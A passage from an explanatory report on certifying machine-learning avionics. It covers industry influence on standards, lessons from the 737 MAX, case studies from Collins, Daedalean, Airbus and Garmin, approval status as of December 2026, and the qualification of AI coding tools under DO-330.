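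Boeing's published work has centred on taxiing by camera, but its researchers are also studying more autonomous aircraft. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), co-authored by Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing in Spain, discusses perception, collision avoidance, and guidance and control for air taxis and similar aircraft. It recommends early contact with regulators, gradual deployment, monitoring in operation and a deterministic fallback. These recommendations draw on existing EASA and FAA guidance, so in this case the regulators influenced the researchers.

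### What the industry asks for

In its policy principles, the Aerospace Industries Association says its members want regulators to judge an AI model by its role in the whole system "rather than by regulating the model itself". The association opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for a conventional system with the same risk, and wants new rules only where there is a real gap.

Equal safety requirements are reasonable if they mean equal limits on failure. A landing aid that misleads pilots is equally unacceptable whether it uses ordinary code or a neural network. But showing that a system meets those limits may take more evidence when it contains a neural network. Neither EASA nor the FAA has accepted the association's view of the model. Both examine the model directly, EASA through learning assurance and the FAA through its six characteristics.

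The association also holds that bias and discrimination fall outside an aviation safety regulator's job. The FAA takes nearly the same position, but its legal authority is enough to explain this, so the agreement does not show that the association's lobbying worked. The association may equally have borrowed from the FAA, since its principles use the FAA's terms "learned AI" and "learning AI". EASA, by contrast, included ethics in its draft specifications.

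Companies could comment on that draft, NPA 2025-07, through EASA's online tool. Once EASA publishes its responses, anyone can compare what companies requested with what EASA changed. That comparison would be much better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary or staff.

Lobbyists sometimes ask for more requirements. In a 2024 paper, the Aerospace Industries Association urged the standards committee to add security guidance to the first issue of its standard, which would have given the association's own members more to do. Subcommittee members from GE, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman prepared the paper. One of them, Anup Raje of Honeywell, is also secretary of EUROCAE's security group. Another, Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, had spent 20 years at the FAA certifying new technology, according to Autonomy Global. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because companies and regulators draw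 on a small pool of specialists.

### The lesson of the 737 MAX

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented recent warning of this in aviation. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a single sensor.

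US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA convened, reviewed this practice and reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

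The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that delegation created conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The committee took the aircraft's compliance with the FAA's rules as evidence that the system itself was flawed.

These findings concern employees who approved their own company's work. Writing a standard in an open committee is different because regulators take part, competitors read each other's proposals, and an authority must recognise the result. The finding about compliance remains relevant because, if a standard has a gap, an honest applicant can meet every requirement and still build a dangerous aircraft.

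The finding about information may matter even more for machine learning. An FAA engineer with a full description of MCAS could have seen that it relied on one sensor. An engineer could not spot such a dependence by reading a neural network's weights, so a regulator depends on the applicant's data, tests and explanations. EASA advises other authorities to ask what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts of an application may need independent assessment.

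Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf. The law would help the FAA learn about a neural network in a particular aircraft, but it does not govern how companies behave on standards committees.

### Have companies captured the rules?

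The limit to level C is the obvious evidence that they haven't. At least one prominent company researcher, Cofer of Collins Aerospace, considers it feasible to go further for small networks, but the committee did not.

However, the limit to levels C and D shows only that the companies did not get everything they might want, not that anyone opposed them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA was going to exclude those levels anyway. Companies may have accepted the limit because they had no method to offer for those levels, or because a standard for levels C and D was the quickest way to get one published.

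The FAA's criticism of the draft is stronger evidence of independence. Although the agency had taken part in AFE 87 and the committee, its officials objected to the standard's emphasis on process. EASA also set its own conditions for recognition.

A company can benefit from demanding requirements as well as lenient ones. A large manufacturer already employs people to produce the records that a process standard requires, so a heavy process may burden its smaller competitors more. A start-up benefits if regulators adopt the process it already follows. There is no public evidence that any company has pushed for a requirement for these reasons, but a reviewer who looked only for weak requirements would miss such a case.

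Regulators could depend less on companies by building their own test sets. With enough pictures of runways that no applicant had seen, EASA or the FAA could check a detector without relying on examples the developer chose. They would have to keep the pictures secret, since a developer who obtained them could train on them, and pay for the flights and labelling, which the companies now fund.

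## From research programme to certified product

A company that helps write the requirements for machine learning must still develop its research into a product and persuade an authority to approve it before the company can sell that product.

### The stages between a result and a product

Companies often track the early part of this work with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. At level 3, a team has shown in the laboratory that its idea can work. At level 6, it has a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the product has worked successfully in service. For example, GE used computer simulations to test a method for calculating fuel-saving flight paths, then built a real-time version at level 6. The scale measures the maturity of a technology, so reaching level 6 does not mean that an authority has approved it.

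The table shows roughly how the levels correspond to the steps of certification.

| Stage | Readiness level | What the company does | What assurance research can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | 1–3 | Shows that a network can do the task | The choice of function, and so how severe a failure could be |
| Prototype | 4–6 | Tests the network in simulators and in flight, and opens talks with the authority | Sensors, network size, data collection, monitor and backup |
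| Certification plan | 6–7 | Lists the rules that apply and agrees how to show compliance with each | The kind and amount of evidence |
| Evidence and audits | 7–8 | Builds and tests the final version | Very little, unless the company repeats earlier work |
| Approval and service | 8–9 | Obtains approval, then delivers and monitors the product | Monitoring, and the treatment of later versions |

Assurance research is most useful before the certification plan, while the design is still easy to change. A team that leaves it until later may discover that its test images come from the same airports as its training images, and have to fly again to collect new ones. It may also find that it needs an independent monitor, which could mean adding a sensor and redoing the safety assessment. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks between authorities and applicants to avoid such surprises.

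Research on assurance can also lead a company to use less machine learning. Autonomy Global reports that Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software (navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness) and conventional methods for the rest. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby also wants hardware and software around each model to detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

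### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level is a real counterpart to the cruise-level adviser in the earlier examples. Like that adviser, it replaces a heavy computation with a compact neural network, leaves the decision to the pilot and has assurance level D.

Collins chose this function because it was low-risk, which let the company and the FAA concentrate on what evidence is needed to certify a neural network. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told a conference panel in 2025 that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path.

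Collins started with a white paper on the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA recorded the agreed method of compliance in an approved issue paper. Ford says Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year.

Level D is undemanding, but Collins had to meet it in full for the network, even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

The issue paper approves a method, but Collins needs further approvals before it can sell a product that uses that method. The paper applies to several technical standard orders (TSOs), the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment, so Collins can use the method for more than one kind of avionics unit. For each unit, Collins must still produce the evidence and obtain the FAA's authorisation. Installing the unit in a particular type of aircraft then requires another approval.

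There is no public sign that the function has got that far. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, reported the issue paper but did not mention an approved unit. Ford called the exercise a success soon afterwards, also without mentioning a product in service. Collins would have had good reason to announce the first approved neural network in a cockpit, so the function is probably not yet flying with airlines.

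The project demonstrated that an applicant and the FAA can agree on what would count as proof for a small network whose answers engineers can compare with those of a conventional algorithm. This result is slightly narrower than Bezzecchi and colleagues' conclusion that machine learning can be certified under existing processes.

### Daedalean's landing and traffic systems

Daedalean worked on harder, camera-based functions. Its visual landing system was meant to help pilots of small aircraft when GPS fails. During the 2021 flights with FAA staff on board, the company tested the system on steep approaches, in sharp rolls and in poor daylight. According to the press release that AVweb published, the system found a runway from almost 5 kilometres away, even though that runway was not in its training data.

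The flights were a useful demonstration but a very small test. Even if the system had succeeded on all 18 approaches, and the approaches were independent, testers could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 15%.

Daedalean nevertheless planned to certify landing guidance at level C in 2023 and, at level B in 2024, an emergency landing system that controls the aircraft. It missed both dates. EASA's initial limit excludes level B, so the emergency landing system had no route to European approval. Landing guidance remained under development. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, described a later test in which a helicopter flew a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation and finished with optical landing guidance.

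Daedalean's first candidate for certification was PilotEye, a simpler product that uses cameras to spot other aircraft and point them out to the pilot. Daedalean developed it with the avionics maker Avidyne. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft, and arranged for EASA to assess the system at the same time.

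The expected approval date slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's roadmap gave 2023, and Avidyne gave AIN (2022) a similar date. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later reported a target of the end of 2024 or early 2025. By mid-2025, the target was the end of that year.

Sylvain Alarie, Daedalean's head of engineering, explained the remaining work to Aerospace Testing International. The authorities carry out four audits:

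1. The company presents its plan for showing compliance.
2. The auditors check whether the requirements and design follow the plan.
3. The company shows about three-quarters of its verification results for the software, the hardware and the model.
4. The company finishes the tests and corrections, and the auditors confirm that everything is in order.

In June 2025, three and a half years after the application, Daedalean was about to start the third audit. Alarie expected the rest to take six months.

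Daedalean had kept the product modest to make approval easier. The system only advises, and pilots are expected to confirm what it reports by looking out of the window. The display is basic because a more elaborate one would have raised more questions about distraction. Daedalean still had to show that the system helps pilots, so it put outside pilots with little training on the system into a replica Robinson R44 cabin with a wrap-around screen and gave them progressively harder scenarios. EASA then has to make its own assessment.

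It is unclear which version would have come first. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, presented the aeroplane version as the leading candidate. Alarie said the first would be a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista, installed on a Robinson.

### A defence company buys Daedalean

Destinus (2026), a European defence company, announced in January that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. It said work on civil aviation would continue, and it listed many military uses for the technology, including navigation without satellites and guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur became the group's chief military program officer.

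The announcement calls Daedalean's technologies "certified", but it names no certificate, authority or aircraft. A few months earlier, in October 2025, AOPA had reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. If Daedalean had since obtained the first such approval, its new owner would surely have said so more prominently.

Daedalean may still be pursuing its civil products after the sale, but they are not its owner's main business. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* described the owner in October 2026 as a missile and drone start-up. Military customers can also use equipment without a civil certificate, so selling to them brings an earlier return on the same research.

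### Airbus's experiments with an airliner

Airbus tested camera-based automation on a much larger aircraft in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), which ran from 2018 to 2020. In December 2019, an A350-1000 took off automatically at Toulouse, using cameras to stay on the runway. Airbus later extended the tests to taxiing and landing.

Airbus says the project involved more than 500 flights. About 450 collected video, and only six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings per flight. Most of the flights therefore gathered data, before any attempt at certification.

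DragonFly, which had begun flight tests on an A350-1000 by early 2023, was designed partly for emergencies. If the crew could no longer fly, the aircraft would choose an airport, divert to it and land. DragonFly also helped pilots taxi. A later project, Optimate, worked on automated taxiing, and Airbus tested some of its technology on an electric truck.

These projects were demonstrators. Experimental aircraft fly with a test crew and special permission, so Airbus could test the cameras and algorithms without first showing that they were safe enough for passengers. ATTOL's roughly 30 automatic landings are far too few to show that the system meets even the limit for a minor failure condition. An airline product would need the evidence and approvals that Collins and Daedalean have been pursuing, at a higher assurance level if it controlled the landing.

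### Garmin landed first, without machine learning

Small aircraft can already land themselves when the pilot is incapacitated. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it activates automatically when the pilot stops responding. The system then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft.

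Autoland does this with conventional software. It gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the runway's position from a database, and a radar altimeter measures height during the last part of the landing. An engineer can write a requirement such as "choose only runways longer than the aircraft needs" and trace it to a line of code. This avoids the problem that makes camera systems hard to certify, because nobody has to specify what a runway looks like.

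Garmin's approach depends on satellite signals, and a database cannot show a vehicle that has stopped on the runway. Camera systems could help with both problems, which is a good reason to keep developing them. But Autoland did not need machine learning for the emergency it was designed to handle.

Approval has also been much easier to repeat across authorities. In August 2026, the Phenom 300EV became the first twin-engine light jet with Autoland. *Embraer Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification With Autoland* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that the Brazilian, US and European authorities all certified the aircraft. Machine learning does not yet have such a common path to approval.

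Conventional software still needs approval on each aircraft type. The FAA approved Autoland for the Epic E1000 AX on 30 September 2026, more than six years after approving it for the Piper. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the decision activated the system on aircraft Epic had already delivered as well as on future ones.

### What authorities had approved by December 2026

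Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager had said that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025, as Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. But as of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had publicly announced approving a machine learning function for installation in a civil aircraft.

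| System | Furthest step on public record | Known approval for civil aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise-level function | Approved FAA issue paper, by September 2025 | None |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Two of four audits complete, third due in summer 2025 | None |
| Daedalean visual landing | Test flights with the FAA in 2021, further tests by 2025 | None |
| Airbus ATTOL and DragonFly | Flights on an experimental airliner | None |
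| Garmin Autoland | In service | Yes, but it uses no machine learning |

The lack of an announcement is not conclusive, because an authority could approve a minor advisory function inside an existing avionics unit without issuing a press release, and a manufacturer might not advertise how the function works. But later accounts also suggest that no AI system had been approved. In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that AI was "being explored" for assistance to aircrew, and it named no approved system. In a July trade overview, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, Military & Aerospace Electronics likewise expected the first certifications to be for narrow functions that engineers can test thoroughly.

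Airlines already use machine learning in software that is not part of the aircraft. Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation* describes SITA OptiClimb, which learns how each aircraft performs and recommends climb speeds for the day's conditions. Its developers update the model with data from completed flights. OptiClimb's advice resembles that of the Collins function, but an airline can adopt it without certifying new avionics. A company may find it hard to justify the cost of putting the network in the cockpit for this kind of fuel-saving advice.

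### What the delays cost

If Daedalean's traffic system has still not been approved, it is almost three years behind its original date. Part of the delay came from Daedalean going first. Alarie said the authorities had not known what they wanted, so the company had to work through many questions with them and helped write the guidance it would then have to follow. He expects later products to be cheaper, because Daedalean can reuse much of the work and the authorities will have seen it before.

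That saving comes only after the first approval, which customers were also waiting for. Alarie said that civil aircraft makers liked the system but feared starting an installation only for EASA to block it. Daedalean's first customer was military. A young company in this position has to pay engineers and auditors for years without much civil revenue, whereas Collins could spend over a year on a procedural test because it had plenty of other products to sell.

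None of these companies has published what certification cost, so outsiders can't tell how much more it costs to certify a neural network than conventional software. Failures are also hard to count, because research projects such as ATTOL end on schedule and pass their results to another project, and a company can stop funding a product without announcing it. The only public sign of a failure may be a target date that passes without an announcement, as Daedalean's did at the end of 2025.

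### AI that writes conventional software

A company can also use AI to develop an aircraft system that contains no AI. For example, a language model could write the ground spoiler code from its requirement, or draft the document that links each requirement to its tests. The aircraft then runs ordinary code, which engineers can read and check under DO-178C.

The tool itself may need qualification under DO-330. DO-178C sets the required tool qualification level (TQL), from 1 for the most rigorous to 5, according to what the tool could get wrong and the assurance level of the software:

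| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It produces part of the airborne software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and developers use the result to skip other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

EASA's September 2026 paper treats AI tools much as DO-330 treats other tools. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified", but developers who rely on a tool without such checks should qualify it in proportion to the risk.

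Qualifying a language model to TQL-1 would be extremely difficult. Its developer would have to write requirements for the model's behaviour and show that it meets them, which raises the same problems as certifying a neural network for flight. Each new version of the model would need its own evidence. Companies will therefore probably use language models as unqualified assistants and check all their output.

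The word "independently" is important here. Suppose a language model misreads the spoiler requirement, which calls for weight on both landing gear legs, and writes:

`if armed and (left_on_ground or right_on_ground)`

If the same model also writes the tests, they may repeat the mistake and require the spoilers to extend when only one wheel has touched down. The code will pass, and the tests can still reach full structural coverage. An engineer who writes a test directly from the requirement would expect the spoilers to stay down in that case and would find the mistake.

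At level A, much of the cost of software lies in reviews and tests, which limits the savings from AI that only speeds up drafting. Developers could reduce that cost by having a small, qualified program check the AI's work, as proof checkers do for neural network verifiers. This works when a program can decide whether the output is right, for example by checking that every requirement has a linked test, but it works less well for judging whether the tests are good.

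Similar tools are appearing for compliance work. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Being a finalist does not mean the tool is approved, and applicants remain responsible for what they submit.

The FAA may also use AI itself. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify novel aircraft such as electric air taxis (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). This was an early statement of interest and didn't specify which tasks AI would do. Sorting documents or finding missing links between them would be relatively safe, but judging whether the evidence is sufficient would be riskier, especially if the applicant had used a similar model to write it, because both models might miss the same mistake.
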